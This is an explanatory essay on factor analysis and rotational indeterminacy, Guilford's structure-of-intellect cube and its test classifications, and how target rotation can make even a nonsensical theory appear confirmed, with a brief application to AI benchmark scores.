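# Guilford's structure-of-intellect cube and the search for factors in AI benchmark scores

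## What factor analysis can and cannot show

J. P. Guilford (1897–1987) was an American psychologist who held that intelligence consists of many separate abilities. He sorted them by what the mind does (the operation), the kind of information it works on (the content) and the form the result takes (the product). These three dimensions form his structure-of-intellect cube, in which he took each cell to be one ability. The evidence for those abilities came from factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, from the correlations among many test scores. Researchers now apply the same method to the benchmark scores of AI systems. Judging whether the cube was right, or whether anyone should copy it for AI, requires knowing what factor analysis can establish.

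### From a table of scores to a factor model

Factor analysis starts with a table that has one row for each person and one column for each test. Tests use different scales, so the analyst rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To get the correlation between two tests, the analyst multiplies each person's two rescaled scores and averages the products over all the people. The correlation is close to 1 when the same people do well on both tests, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. These correlations go into a square table, R, with a row and a column for every test. The usual analysis then uses only R, not the individual people's scores.

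The factor model describes one person's scores like this:

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of the person's p rescaled test scores, and f is the list of the person's positions on m factors, where m is smaller than p. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with p rows and m columns. Each entry, called a loading, is the weight of one factor in one test's score. The remainder is e. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that this is a regression whose predictors nobody observes.

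If the leftovers in e are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, the correlations among the tests must have the form

R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) holds the variances of the leftovers. Ψ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so in this model any correlation between two different tests comes from the factors. When the factors are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Oblique factors may correlate, so the calculation also has to include the correlations in Φ.

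A test's communality is the share of its variance that comes from the common factors. L. L. Thurstone, the Chicago psychologist who turned factor analysis into a method for several factors at once, coined the term. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) divided the rest of the variance into chance error and a specific part, which reflects something real that no other test in the battery measures. What counts as specific therefore depends on the other tests in the battery, and an ability that only one test measures cannot show up as a common factor. When Thurstone had 1,300 raters describe acquaintances with a list of adjectives, "talented" had a specific share of nearly 0.60, presumably because hardly anything else on the list referred to intellect.

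The model also takes for granted that abilities *add*. Thurstone was open about this: without the assumption, he wrote, "the solution seems well-nigh hopeless".

### One set of correlations, six descriptions

Suppose there are two verbal tests, two spatial tests and two uncorrelated factors. Each verbal test loads 0.8 on the first factor and 0.3 on the second, and each spatial test loads 0.3 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The two verbal tests then correlate 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.73, as do the two spatial tests. The communality of every test is also 0.73. A verbal test and a spatial test correlate 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48.

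If we plot the tests as points on a graph, using their loadings as coordinates, and turn both axes by 45 degrees without moving the points, the verbal tests' new coordinates are (0.8 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.78 and (0.8 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.35, and the spatial tests' are 0.78 and −0.35. Before rounding, the squares of these numbers are 0.605 and 0.125. The correlation is therefore 0.605 + 0.125 = 0.73 within a pair and 0.605 − 0.125 = 0.48 between pairs, exactly as before. But the psychological interpretation is different. The factors are now a general ability that all four tests measure equally well and a contrast between people who are better at verbal tasks and people who are better at spatial ones, rather than a mostly verbal ability and a mostly spatial one.

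Turning the axes is called rotation, and 45 degrees is only one choice. Each row of the following table gives the same correlations, apart from rounding.

| Description | Loadings of each verbal test | Loadings of each spatial test | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed abilities | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0 |
| General factor and a contrast | 0.78, 0.35 | 0.78, −0.35 | 0 |
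| Verbal factor, with a spatial remainder | 0.85, 0 | 0.56, 0.64 | 0 |
| Spatial factor, with a verbal remainder | 0.56, 0.64 | 0.85, 0 | 0 |
| Separate verbal and spatial abilities | 0.85, 0 | 0, 0.85 | 0.66 |
| General factor and two group factors | 0.69, 0.50, 0 | 0.69, 0, 0.50 | 0 |

The description with two group factors uses three factors when two would be enough. Thurstone considered this legitimate and compared it to resolving a single force into components along any convenient axes.

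The table works because, for any invertible square matrix T, the product Λf equals (ΛT)(T⁻¹f), so new loadings and new factors give the same scores. *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric* (2019) makes the same point for correlated factors, where infinitely many pairs of Λ and Φ produce the same R. A bigger sample does not help, because the ambiguity would remain even if the analyst knew the correlations in the whole population. The analyst has to add restrictions from outside the data. By Peeters's count, m factors need at least m² − m restrictions, which is 2 for two factors and 132 for twelve. Requiring the factors to be uncorrelated supplies half of them.

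Rotation does not change the communalities or the minimum number of factors. Thurstone showed that this minimum is the rank of the correlation table once the communalities replace the 1s on its diagonal. The rank is the largest number of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others, and in the example it is 2. Sampling error keeps this rule from working exactly in real data, so analysts use other criteria, such as testing whether one more factor improves the fit by more than chance would, or checking which number of factors best predicts new data. Rotation also preserves the clusters, so the verbal tests belong together on any axes, but treating verbal ability as independent of spatial ability is a choice of axes.

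### Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's primary abilities

This ambiguity is part of the oldest dispute in the field. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) introduced the theory of a general factor, later known as g. He had noticed that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects all correlated, and proposed that marks in each subject depended on one common ability plus something specific to that subject. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the correlations among any four tests satisfy r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₄ × r₃₂, which Spearman called the tetrad equation.

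This prediction fails in the example, where the two products should be equal but are 0.53 (0.73 × 0.73) and 0.23 (0.48 × 0.48). It also failed for large batteries of real tests, by more than sampling error could explain, according to the lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Factor Analysis* (2010). Thurstone complained that investigators had made the equation hold by choosing tests with only one thing in common or by discarding tests that violated it. In this way, one could assemble several batteries that each satisfied the equation, each with its own "g". Thurstone took a failed tetrad to mean that one common factor was not enough, but he did not think it refuted general intelligence.

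Thurstone then reanalysed twenty tests that William Brown had offered in support of the single-factor theory. Two factors accounted for the correlations, and the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual cluster. Brown interpreted the perceptual cluster as g and the remainder as verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster g and the perceptual remainder the special ability. These are the two descriptions with a remainder in the table above, and they fit equally well.

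Early on, Thurstone preferred to run the axes along the edge of the cloud of tests rather than through its middle. An axis through the middle gives a general factor, but it forces some negative loadings onto the other axes, and it is hard to say what a negative ability would be. Avoiding negative loadings still leaves many possible positions for the axes. In the example, the axes of the two mixed abilities can turn about 21 degrees either way before any loading goes negative.

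Thurstone's fuller rule is simple structure. Hitchcock, in course notes from the University of South Carolina, lists its conditions: every test should have at least one zero loading; every factor should have at least as many zero loadings as there are factors; any two factors should share very few tests; and with four or more factors, many tests should load on neither factor in a given pair. In the example, no pair of uncorrelated factors meets even the first condition. The separate verbal and spatial abilities meet all of them, but only if the two abilities are allowed to correlate, at 0.66. Each test then loads on at most one ability, which *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) defines as perfect simple structure.

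Simple structure is a reasonable assumption if most abilities matter for some tests and not for others, but it can be wrong. If some influence does act on all four tests, the rule moves it from the loadings to the correlation between the factors, where a second factor analysis can find it. This is roughly what happened with Thurstone's primary abilities. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) factored the correlations among 170 first-year engineering students' scores on tests of the seven abilities and found a general factor alongside reasoning, verbal and (tentatively) memory factors. Thurstone and his wife, the psychologist Thelma Thurstone, had already found a general factor in eighth-grade children. In *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses*, Holzinger and Harman (1938) applied bi-factor analysis, which fits a general factor together with narrower group factors,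 as in the last row of the table, to Thurstone's own battery of 57 tests. Their group factors agreed closely with the abilities that Thurstone had described.

One table of correlations can support both a single general ability and several separate ones, so on this evidence the choice between them is partly a false one. The remaining disagreement is about which description corresponds to something in the mind. Settling that takes another kind of evidence, which Thurstone expected to come from genetics.

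### Testing a pattern, and what a good fit leaves open

All the rotations so far belong to exploratory factor analysis, in which the analyst leaves every loading free and then looks for readable axes. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst fixes some loadings in advance, usually at zero, and tests whether the restricted model can still reproduce R. For example, four tests have six correlations. An exploratory model with two uncorrelated factors has eight loadings, less one for the free choice of angle, which leaves seven unknowns, so it can usually fit any set of correlations. The confirmatory model with separate verbal and spatial abilities has only five unknowns, four loadings and one factor correlation, so it makes one prediction that real data could contradict. If V₁ and V₂ are the verbal tests and S₁ and S₂ the spatial ones, the correlation of V₁ with S₁ times that of V₂ with S₂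 must equal the correlation of V₁ with S₂ times that of V₂ with S₁.

In target rotation, a researcher writes down a pattern and rotates an exploratory solution as close to it as possible. The rotation does not change the solution's fit to R, so it is not a confirmatory test, though it looks a lot like one. More generally, the result of rotating towards a readable pattern is "often satisfying, but has no necessary connection to reality", according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto.

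A factor model can pass a test it could have failed and still be wrong about the causes. The Carnegie Mellon University notes include a simulation of the Thomson sampling model, an old rival to g. This model has no general ability, only 500 small, independent ones, and each test draws on a random selection of them. The tests correlate because their selections overlap. In a simulated sample of 50 cases and 11 tests, a one-factor model fitted well (p = 0.527), and its single factor accounted for 39% of the variance. We would therefore expect to see a general factor whether the tests shared one common cause or drew on hundreds.

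Even with the rotation fixed, each person's factor scores remain undetermined. Each person has four test scores but six unknowns, two factor scores and four leftovers. Peeters stresses that infinitely many sets of factor scores satisfy the model. The indeterminacy is modest for the general factor in the example, where any two such sets correlate at least 0.80. For the contrast factor they could correlate as little as 0.30, so two analysts with the same data and loadings might rank the same people quite differently. Adding tests reduces the indeterminacy, which vanishes as their number grows without limit.

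### Guilford and the Aptitudes Research Project

Guilford rejected the idea of a single general intelligence before there was a method for replacing it. According to Comrey's *Joy Paul Guilford* (1993), he gave children intelligence tests while he was a student in Nebraska, and their uneven results across areas convinced him that intelligence was a composite. He later attended Thurstone's evening seminars in Chicago. According to Sisk's *J.P. Guilford* (2022), he also worked through factor analysis there in some detail with Spearman, who was visiting.

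From 1942 to 1945 Guilford directed research for the US Army Air Corps on tests for selecting pilots, bombardiers and navigators, which gave him more data than anyone in the field had had before. Comrey, a former collaborator, credits the work with identifying some twenty-five ability factors and cutting the failure rate in pilot training to a third of its earlier level. *Measure Found For Aptitudes*, a newspaper report of the time, reported that Guilford had announced six previously unrecognised factors and signs of at least ten more. One was a "space factor", an awareness of whether objects lie to the right or left, up or down, nearer or farther. The drop in failures is good evidence for the tests but much weaker evidence for the factors, because rotating a set of factors doesn't change the best prediction one can make from them.

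After the war Guilford returned to the University of Southern California, where the Office of Naval Research paid him to study the selection of scientists and technologists. This work became the Aptitudes Research Project, and the Navy renewed its contract over some twenty years. In an early study from the project, *A Factor-Analytic Study of Reasoning Abilities*, Green, Guilford and colleagues (1953) gave 32 tests to 144 officer candidates and 139 air cadets. They rotated the axes graphically, two at a time, kept the factors uncorrelated, and interpreted twelve of them. Twelve axes form 66 pairs, so they had a great deal of room for judgement about where to stop rotating.

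One result was that induction, which psychologists had treated as a single ability, seemed to split into three, and that the reasoning factors did not always carry over from one kind of test material to another. If abilities divide by material as well as by mental process, a plain list of them soon becomes unmanageable. By the early 1950s Guilford wanted a system for classifying the factors, and in 1955 he presented the first version of the cube. Guilford and Hoepfner's (1966) report for the Navy, *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, describes a version with 120 cells.

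### The same algebra with AI systems as the rows

The equations above also apply when each row of data is an AI system, such as a language model, and each column is a benchmark. Then x is one system's rescaled benchmark scores, f is its position on the factors, a loading is the weight of a factor in a benchmark's score, and R contains the correlations between benchmarks across systems. Suppose two coding benchmarks correlate 0.73 with each other, two factual recall benchmarks do the same, and each coding benchmark correlates 0.48 with each recall benchmark. All six descriptions in the table then apply with new labels. One analyst could report a general capability and a coding-versus-recall contrast, another could report two capabilities that correlate 0.66, and the two descriptions would fit the scores equally well.

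In both settings, a factor describes differences among the rows. If every system in the table can parse an English sentence equally well, parsing adds nothing to any correlation and produces no factor, even if every benchmark depends on it. The standard model also treats the rows as independent draws from a population. This approximation is tolerable for several hundred air cadets but more doubtful for AI systems that are successive versions of one another.

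## How the cube generates abilities and tests

The version of the cube that Guilford and Hoepfner described in 1966 has 120 cells, because any of its five operations can go with any of its four contents and any of its six products (5 × 4 × 6 = 120).

### The fifteen categories

The cube has five operations. Cognition (C) is recognising or understanding information. Memory (M) is retaining information and giving it back in the form it was learned, in response to the same cues. Divergent production (D) is generating new information from old, with emphasis on the number and variety of answers. Convergent production (N) also generates new information from old, but there is one correct or conventionally best answer. Evaluation (E) is deciding whether information meets a standard, such as correctness, suitability or adequacy.

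Figural content (F) is concrete information, such as a shape we see or a rhythm we hear. Symbolic content (S) consists of signs that have no significance in themselves, such as letters, digits and musical notes, and it includes words when only their spelling matters. Semantic content (M) is meaning, usually the meaning of words, though a picture can carry it too. Behavioral content (B) covers our own and other people's moods, wishes, intentions and thoughts, which we mostly pick up without words.

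Among the products, a unit (U) is a single item of information, such as one word or figure. A class (C) is the idea behind a group of items with something in common. A relation (R) is a definite connection between items, and a system (S) is an organised whole with interacting parts. A transformation (T) is a change in information or in its function. An implication (I) is something the information leads one to expect, such as a consequence or a likely cause. Guilford and Hoepfner distinguished implications from relations only by degree, describing implications as more general and less definable connections.

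### Changing one letter at a time

The three-letter code gives the operation first, then the content, then the product. The same letter can mean different things in different positions. In MMC, for example, the first M is memory, the second M is semantic and the C is classes. CMU is the cognition of semantic units, or in practice, knowing what words mean. The table below starts with CMU and changes one letter at a time, using tests from Guilford and Hoepfner's list.

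| Code | Change from CMU | Test | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU | None | Verbal Comprehension | Answers multiple-choice vocabulary questions |
| MMU | Memory | Recalled Words | Recalls words from a page studied earlier |
| DMU | Divergent production | Ideational Fluency | Lists things that are, say, white and edible |
| NMU | Convergent production | Word-Group Naming | Names the class to which five words belong |
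| EMU | Evaluation | Double Descriptions | Picks the thing that best fits two descriptions |
| CFU | Figural | Gestalt Completion | Names objects in partly blotted-out silhouettes |
| CSU | Symbolic | Disemvoweled Words | Recognises words without their vowels |
| CBU | Behavioral | Faces | Finds the man's face that expresses the same feeling as a woman's |
| CMC | Classes | Word Classification | Picks the word that does not belong with three others |
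| CMR | Relations | Verbal Analogies I | Picks the word that completes an analogy |
| CMS | Systems | Necessary Arithmetical Operations | Says which two operations would solve a problem |
| CMT | Transformations | Similarities | Gives up to six ways in which two objects are alike |
| CMI | Implications | Pertinent Questions | Writes questions that would help someone make a decision |

Some of these placements are not obvious. Similarities and Pertinent Questions both reward several answers, which sounds like divergent production, and Word-Group Naming counts as a test of units although it asks for the name of a class. Guilford had a good argument for placing the arithmetic test under semantic systems. A typical item gives the size and price of a building plot and asks how to find the price per square foot. Test-takers should choose multiplication and division, but they don't have to do the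 calculation. Because this test measures the same ability as ordinary arithmetic reasoning, Guilford concluded that the ability lies in understanding how the problem fits together.

### From 120 cells to 150 and 180

Some cells turned out to hold more than one ability. In *Three Faces of Intellect* (1959; Czech translation *Tři tváře intelektu*, 2013), Guilford listed separate factors for sights, sounds and movements in the cell for cognition of figural units. Guilford suggested that the senses might need a fourth axis. The 1966 list used suffixes instead, with CFU-V for the visual ability and CFU-A for the auditory one.

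Guilford later split figural content into visual and auditory, which made 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 cells. Butler (1990), in *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Selected Factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*, dates this change to 1981. A last paper, *Some Changes in the Structure-of-Intellect Model* (1988), published the year after Guilford's death, divided memory into recording and retention, which made 6 × 5 × 6 = 180 cells. It cited research in support of both splits. According to Butler, recording means fixing new information and includes some of what psychologists call short-term memory, while retention means remembering and recalling that information over short or long periods.

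Because the axes cross, each split created 30 new cells, whether or not anyone had evidence for all of them. The splits were also somewhat selective. The 1966 list had visual and auditory versions of symbolic units as well, with tests such as picking out the words of a song, but the 180-cell cube still has only one symbolic category.

### Empty cells as predictions

Unlike a list of known abilities, the cube has empty cells that show where undiscovered abilities might be. In 1959 Guilford knew of about fifty intellectual factors, and the cube had room for up to 120. Since its first version, researchers had found twelve factors that it predicted. The known memory factors involved only units, relations and systems, and Guilford expected to find others for classes, transformations and implications. He added the whole behavioral column on purely theoretical grounds, to cover what people had called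 social intelligence.

By 1966 much of this had apparently come true. Guilford and Hoepfner marked 79 of the 120 cells as demonstrated. They now had memory factors for all six products with both symbolic and semantic content, and cognition factors for all six products with behavioral content. In a test for one of these cognition factors, CBS, people chose the missing panel of a cartoon strip by working out what the characters were thinking and feeling. Of the 41 cells still unfilled, 24 were behavioral.

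*Abilities Pertaining to Classes and the Learning of Concepts* (Dunham, Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966), a study of the twenty cells for classes, gives the best account of how the project filled a gap. When the study began, the researchers considered twelve of the twenty abilities known. The other eight included the convergent production of figural classes (NFC) and of symbolic classes (NSC), and the researchers had to write tests for both.

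Researchers could deduce a task directly from a cell's three categories, or they could adapt a successful test from a neighbouring cell. Word Grouping, for example, was already a test of NMC, the convergent production of semantic classes. It gives a person twelve familiar words to sort into four classes, with no word left over and none used twice, so that only one arrangement is correct. Replacing the words with nonsense syllables gave Letter Grouping, for NSC, and replacing them with drawings gave Figure Grouping, for NFC. Researchers could also make an NSC test by adapting a divergent-production test. A test of DSC asks people to group and regroup a list of nonsense words in as many ways as they can, and adding enough restrictions on the grouping makes the test convergent.

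A test's content category depends on the property a person has to notice, not on the material on the page. Alternate Letter Groups shows eight capital letters, but people sort them by features such as curves and parallel lines, so Dunham and colleagues counted it as figural. Memory for Word Classes uses familiar words but groups them by spelling, so it is symbolic.

Dunham and colleagues wrote sixteen new tests in this way and gave them, with 27 older ones, to high-school students, 177 of whom completed everything. They reported factors for both NFC and NSC, and 34 of their 36 tests of classes had loadings consistent with the cells they were chosen for. Such results depend heavily on the rotation, which in this case aimed at the predicted pattern. The prediction that an empty cell will be filled is also fairly hard to refute, because it has no deadline and researchers can blame a test that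 fails to show the expected factor and write another.

### Three claims in one cube

The cube combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that its axes are a useful way to classify *tasks*. Checking this doesn't require factor analysis. It is true to the extent that people who know the definitions agree on which cell a test belongs in, and that the cells suggest worthwhile tests nobody had thought of.

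The second claim, that each cell is a distinct ability, is much stronger. Two tests of the same cell must have something in common beyond what they share with tests in neighbouring cells. If a person's vocabulary score were just the sum of a skill at cognition, a skill with meanings and a skill with units, and other scores worked the same way, the cube would still classify every test correctly, but there would be only fifteen abilities instead of 120. This is the additive model, whereas the cell model has one factor for every cell. Guilford's scheme also allowed broader factors. Butler describes cells at the first level, pairs of categories such as the evaluation of behavioral information at the second, and the fifteen single categories at the third.

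Guilford's third claim, for most of the project, was that the abilities are uncorrelated. This does not follow from the second claim, because distinct traits can be correlated, as height and weight are. Guilford eventually dropped the third claim, and the evidence supports it less well than the second. In *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981), Kelderman, Mellenbergh and Elshout found that uncorrelated factors did not fit seven of Guilford's data sets, while a version of his scheme with correlated factors fitted better than the alternative they tried.

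### How firmly a task belongs to its cell

All three claims depend on knowing which cell a task belongs to, but one test can belong to two cells, depending on how it is scored. The Utility Test asks people to list uses for a brick and for a wooden pencil. If the scorer counts the answers, the test measures DMU, the divergent production of semantic units. If the scorer counts how often an answer shifts to a different kind of use from the one before, it measures DMC, the divergent production of semantic classes. Guilford imagined one person who would list eight things to build with bricks, such as a house, a barn and a chimney, and another who would list eight quite different uses, such as holding a door open, weighing down paper and throwing the brick at a dog. Both people score 8 for fluency, but the first makes no shifts and the second could make as many as seven.

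So a cell belongs to a score and not to a test, which seems reasonable. The history of the shift score gives the cube some support. Guilford's group at first called the factor behind it "spontaneous flexibility". Dunham and colleagues recount that the researchers realised only later that a person who keeps finding new kinds of use is reclassifying the brick. A test that asks people to regroup a list of words then turned out to measure the same factor, though the two tasks seem to have little in common. However, the two brick scores are hardly independent, because someone who gives three answers can make at most two shifts.

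Arithmetic is harder to classify. The Numerical Operations test covers adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In 1959 Guilford treated skill with numbers as the convergent production of symbolic implications (NSI), since the numbers in a sum determine its answer. In 1966 the test appeared under *memory* for symbolic implications (MSI), next to a test of recalling arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers. The new definition of NSI required that the person had not practised the deduction, and most adults have practised 7 × 8 so often that they remember the answer. The cell therefore depends on who is taking the test, since a child who has to add up seven eights would be deducing the answer.

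Simple arithmetic was not the only thing to move between the 1959 article and the 1966 list.

| Task | Cell in 1959 | Cell in 1966 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | Convergent production of symbolic implications | Memory for symbolic implications | Operation |
| Form Reasoning (equations made of shapes) | Convergent production of figural implications | Convergent production of symbolic implications | Content |
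| Expressional Fluency (sentences from given initial letters) | Divergent production of symbolic systems | Divergent production of semantic systems | Content |
| Repeating a series of letters or digits | Memory for symbolic units | Memory for symbolic systems | Product |
| Recalling pairs of words | Memory for semantic relations | Memory for semantic implications | Product |
| Apparatus Test (improvements to appliances) | Evaluation of implications | Cognition of semantic implications | Operation |
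| Social Institutions (faults in institutions) | Evaluation of implications | Cognition of semantic transformations | Operation and product |

The last two rows are particularly awkward because Guilford gave the Apparatus Test and Social Institutions as two measures of one factor in 1959, but in 1966 they were in different cells.

Sign Changes II, in which test takers decide which changes of sign would turn an expression into a correct equation, also moved to a different cell. Guilford and Hoepfner note that they used to recommend it for ESR, the evaluation of symbolic relations, but in 1966 it was a test of ESC, the evaluation of symbolic classes. They don't explain the move. Going by the definitions alone, ESR looks like the better choice, because an equation is a relation and it is hard to see how the task involves classes.

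In Number-Group Naming, the test-taker says what three numbers have in common. The 1966 list puts the test under CSC, the cognition of symbolic classes, but very similar tests with words or pictures measure NMU. Dunham and colleagues explained the difference by what people find hard. With words and pictures, the common property is easy to see but can be hard to name, while with numbers it is hard to see but easy to name. This is plausible, and in their data the number test loaded 0.53 on CSC and only 0.27 on NMU. Butler, however, gives the same test as an example of NSU, the convergent production of symbolic units, which differs from Guilford's classification in both operation and product. Butler's reason is that the person has to find a common property, which is almost word for word the 1966 definition of CSC. This could be a slip, but Butler knew the cube well enough to have written a doctoral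 thesis on it.

A test measures whichever step people differ on. Tests of memory for classes or the production of classes would partly measure cognition if some people failed to recognise the classes. Dunham and colleagues therefore tried to make the classes so obvious that everyone would recognise them, but they did not always succeed.

In their study the contents were easy to separate, and no test of classes loaded appreciably on a factor for a different content. Nearly all the errors were between cognition and production, more often convergent than divergent production. For example, they wrote Letter-Group Exclusion, an odd-one-out test, for CSC, but it loaded on NSC. They later reasoned that finding the odd one out means sorting the items into two classes, one with a single member. That may be right, but Word Classification has the same format and still loaded on a cognition factor.

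Moving a test when the data don't fit its label is ordinary scientific practice, and seven years of new results ought to change some labels. But each move weakens the claim that the definitions predict the factors. If the definitions allow a test to go in either of two cells, and the researchers choose one after seeing the correlations, then finding the test on the "right" factor gives that claim little support.

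### Guilford's case for the scheme

Guilford's main argument for the cube was that it organized a growing number of factors. Earlier researchers had given them unrelated names such as "word fluency", "general reasoning" and "perceptual speed", and the cube showed how each resembled the others. Guilford regarded this unifying theory as the project's most important result. In *Cognitive psychology's ambiguities* (1982), he still made a version of this argument, offering the cube as a set of rigorously defined terms for a field whose researchers often misunderstood one another. The argument depends only on the first of the three claims, that the axes classify tasks usefully.

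In the 1959 article, Guilford went further, holding that the five operations are five ways in which the mind functions, and that factors found in the differences between people also show what people have in common. The second claim is doubtful, since factor analysis misses whatever everyone does equally well. Guilford still drew a lesson for schools. Psychologists of the time mostly thought of a pupil as something like a vending machine, which learns what to deliver for each coin. Guilford's model treats the pupil as more like a computer that takes in information, stores it, uses it to produce more and checks the result, a view he expected to sound like heresy.

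The cube also gave creativity a place within intelligence. Comrey's memoir, in a passage that also appears in USC Dornsife's *Late professor's revolutionary model of intelligence valued creativity, critical thinking*, describes Guilford as particularly aware that traditional intelligence tests had no measures of creativity. A test in which every question has one right answer can reward convergent production, but not divergent production, which involves thinking of many good answers. Divergent production has 24 of the cube's 120 cells, the same number as each other operation, and by 1966 Guilford and Hoepfner counted 16 of them as demonstrated.

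In one test, people write titles for a short story about a missionary who would rather be boiled by cannibals than marry their princess. Plain titles, such as "Death in Africa", count towards fluency (DMU), and clever ones count towards originality, which Guilford identified with the divergent production of semantic transformations (DMT). Guilford illustrated the difference between having ideas and judging them with a remark attributed to Clement Attlee, that Winston Churchill had about ten ideas on any subject but did not know which was the good one. In the cube's terms, Churchill was strong in divergent production and perhaps weak in evaluation.

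Guilford thought that schools probably gave students too little practice in divergent thinking compared with convergent thinking and evaluation. One could accept this without believing in 120 abilities, or even in fifty. In 1959 he allowed that the cube might not last and that someone might propose a different kind of scheme, but the idea that there are many intellectual abilities seemed to him to have become established already.

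## Rotating factors towards the theory

According to Butler, the Aptitudes Research Project's early rotations by hand made it difficult to find meaningful factors that could be replicated. The project later switched to target rotation by computer, using the loadings predicted by the cube as the target. The 1966 study of the cells for classes, which reported factors for two empty cells, is a good case for examining how much target rotation contributed to such results.

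### Sixteen factors from 177 students

Dunham and colleagues tested juniors and seniors at a high school in Southern California for nine hours over three days. They never put two tests of the same cell in one booklet. If they had, a student who was tired during that booklet would have done badly on both tests, making them look more closely related than they were. A flu epidemic cut the sample from 271 students to the 177 who completed everything.

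Adding the students' sex to the 43 test scores gave 44 variables and 946 correlations. The researchers expected fifteen abilities to show up, eleven for classes and four others, such as vocabulary (CMU), that might affect the scores. They reserved one more factor for differences between boys and girls, so they extracted sixteen. The number came from the theory, and the procedure did not test whether fewer would have been enough.

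Sixteen factors were probably too many. If each variable contributes one unit of variance, the first factor before rotation accounted for 15.22 of the 44 units and the sixteenth for only 0.33. John Horn, an American psychologist who became one of Guilford's main critics, had proposed a check in 1965. The analyst factors random numbers for the same number of people and tests, then keeps only the factors from the real data that are larger than the random ones. With 65 ability measures and 297 people, which is more people than Dunham and colleagues had, Horn's check reduced the number of factors from sixteen to nine.

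The communalities also look suspicious. A test's communality should not exceed its reliability, the share of its variance that is not chance error, because factors shared with other tests cannot explain chance error. Yet the sixteen factors accounted for 67% of the variance in Figure Exclusion, whose estimated reliability was 0.46, and 64% in Word Grouping, whose estimated reliability was 0.50. Both reliability estimates might be too low, but some of the factors were probably fitting noise.

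### How target rotation works

The project used a procedure that the psychologist Norman Cliff published in 1966. Let Λ be the table of loadings before rotation, here with 44 rows and 16 columns, and let B be the target, a table of the same size. The procedure finds the square matrix T that minimizes the sum of squared differences between matching entries of the rotated loadings, ΛT, and B. T must also keep the axes at right angles, so that the factors stay uncorrelated. This means that TᵀT = I, where I is the identity matrix.

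If ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of a table's squared entries and tr for the sum of the entries on a square table's diagonal, then

‖ΛT − B‖² = ‖Λ‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(TᵀΛᵀB)

The first term on the right is the sum of the communalities, which rotation cannot change, and the second depends only on the target. So the analyst can reduce the distance only by increasing tr(TᵀΛᵀB), which is the sum of the products of each rotated loading and its target. Loadings with a target of zero add nothing to this sum, so target rotation makes the predicted loadings as large as possible overall. The other loadings shrink only because the squares of each test's loadings have to add up to its communality.

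There is an exact solution. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, gives

ΛᵀB = UDVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal matrices like T, and D has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into the trace gives tr(ZD), with Z = VᵀTᵀU. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can be larger than 1. The trace therefore can't exceed the sum of the numbers in D, and it reaches that sum when Z = I, which means

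T = UVᵀ

For any target, this formula gives the closest rotation, but that rotation may not be very close to the target.

### A nonsensical theory that passes

The two verbal and two spatial tests from the earlier example are enough to show the problem. Suppose the analyst starts from the description with a general factor and a contrast, where each verbal test loads 0.78 and 0.35 and each spatial test loads 0.78 and −0.35. A sensible theory assigns the verbal tests to one factor and the spatial tests to the other. The target for each test is 0.85, the square root of its communality, on its own factor and zero on the other one. Then

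ΛᵀB = [1.33, 1.33; 0.60, −0.60]

with a semicolon between the rows. The numbers in D are 1.88 and 0.85, and the best rotation is

T = [0.71, 0.71; 0.71, −0.71]

This turns the axes by 45 degrees, reverses one of them, and gives every test a loading of 0.80 on its predicted factor and 0.30 on the other.

Suppose instead that the theory makes no sense: the first verbal test and the first spatial test measure one ability, and the second verbal test and the second spatial test measure another. Then ΛᵀB = [1.33, 1.33; 0, 0], and the numbers in D are 1.88 and 0. Because of the zero, two rotations are equally good, and one of them is the same T as before.

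| Test | Sensible theory: predicted factor | Sensible theory: other factor | Nonsensical theory: predicted factor | Nonsensical theory: other factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verbal test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Second verbal test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| First spatial test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Second spatial test | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Dunham and colleagues counted a test as loading on a factor if the loading was 0.30 or higher. By that rule, all four tests load on the factors each theory predicts. The distance from the target distinguishes the theories, at 0.37 for the sensible one and 2.08 for the other, but someone who only checks whether the predicted loadings reach 0.30 would accept both.

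Rotating two factors requires choosing only one angle. Sixteen axes form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, and each pair adds an angle, so the researchers could adjust 120 angles to satisfy 43 predictions about tests. They couldn't have satisfied every possible set of 43 predictions perfectly, because rotation moves all the tests together, and two tests that correlate strongly stay close to each other whatever the theory predicts. But 120 angles gave them far more ways to get loadings above a low threshold than one angle would have.

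### Changing the target

For the first target, Dunham and colleagues gave each test one nonzero entry, on the factor for its cell. The entry was the square root of the test's communality, as in the example. This target represents each test as measuring only one common ability. Letter Classification, for instance, had a communality of 0.62, so its target on CSC, the cognition of symbolic classes, was 0.79.

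When some tests didn't load as predicted, the researchers changed the target values for those tests and rotated again. They repeated this several times before accepting a rotation. The later targets were therefore based partly on the results of earlier rotations as well as on predictions from the cube.

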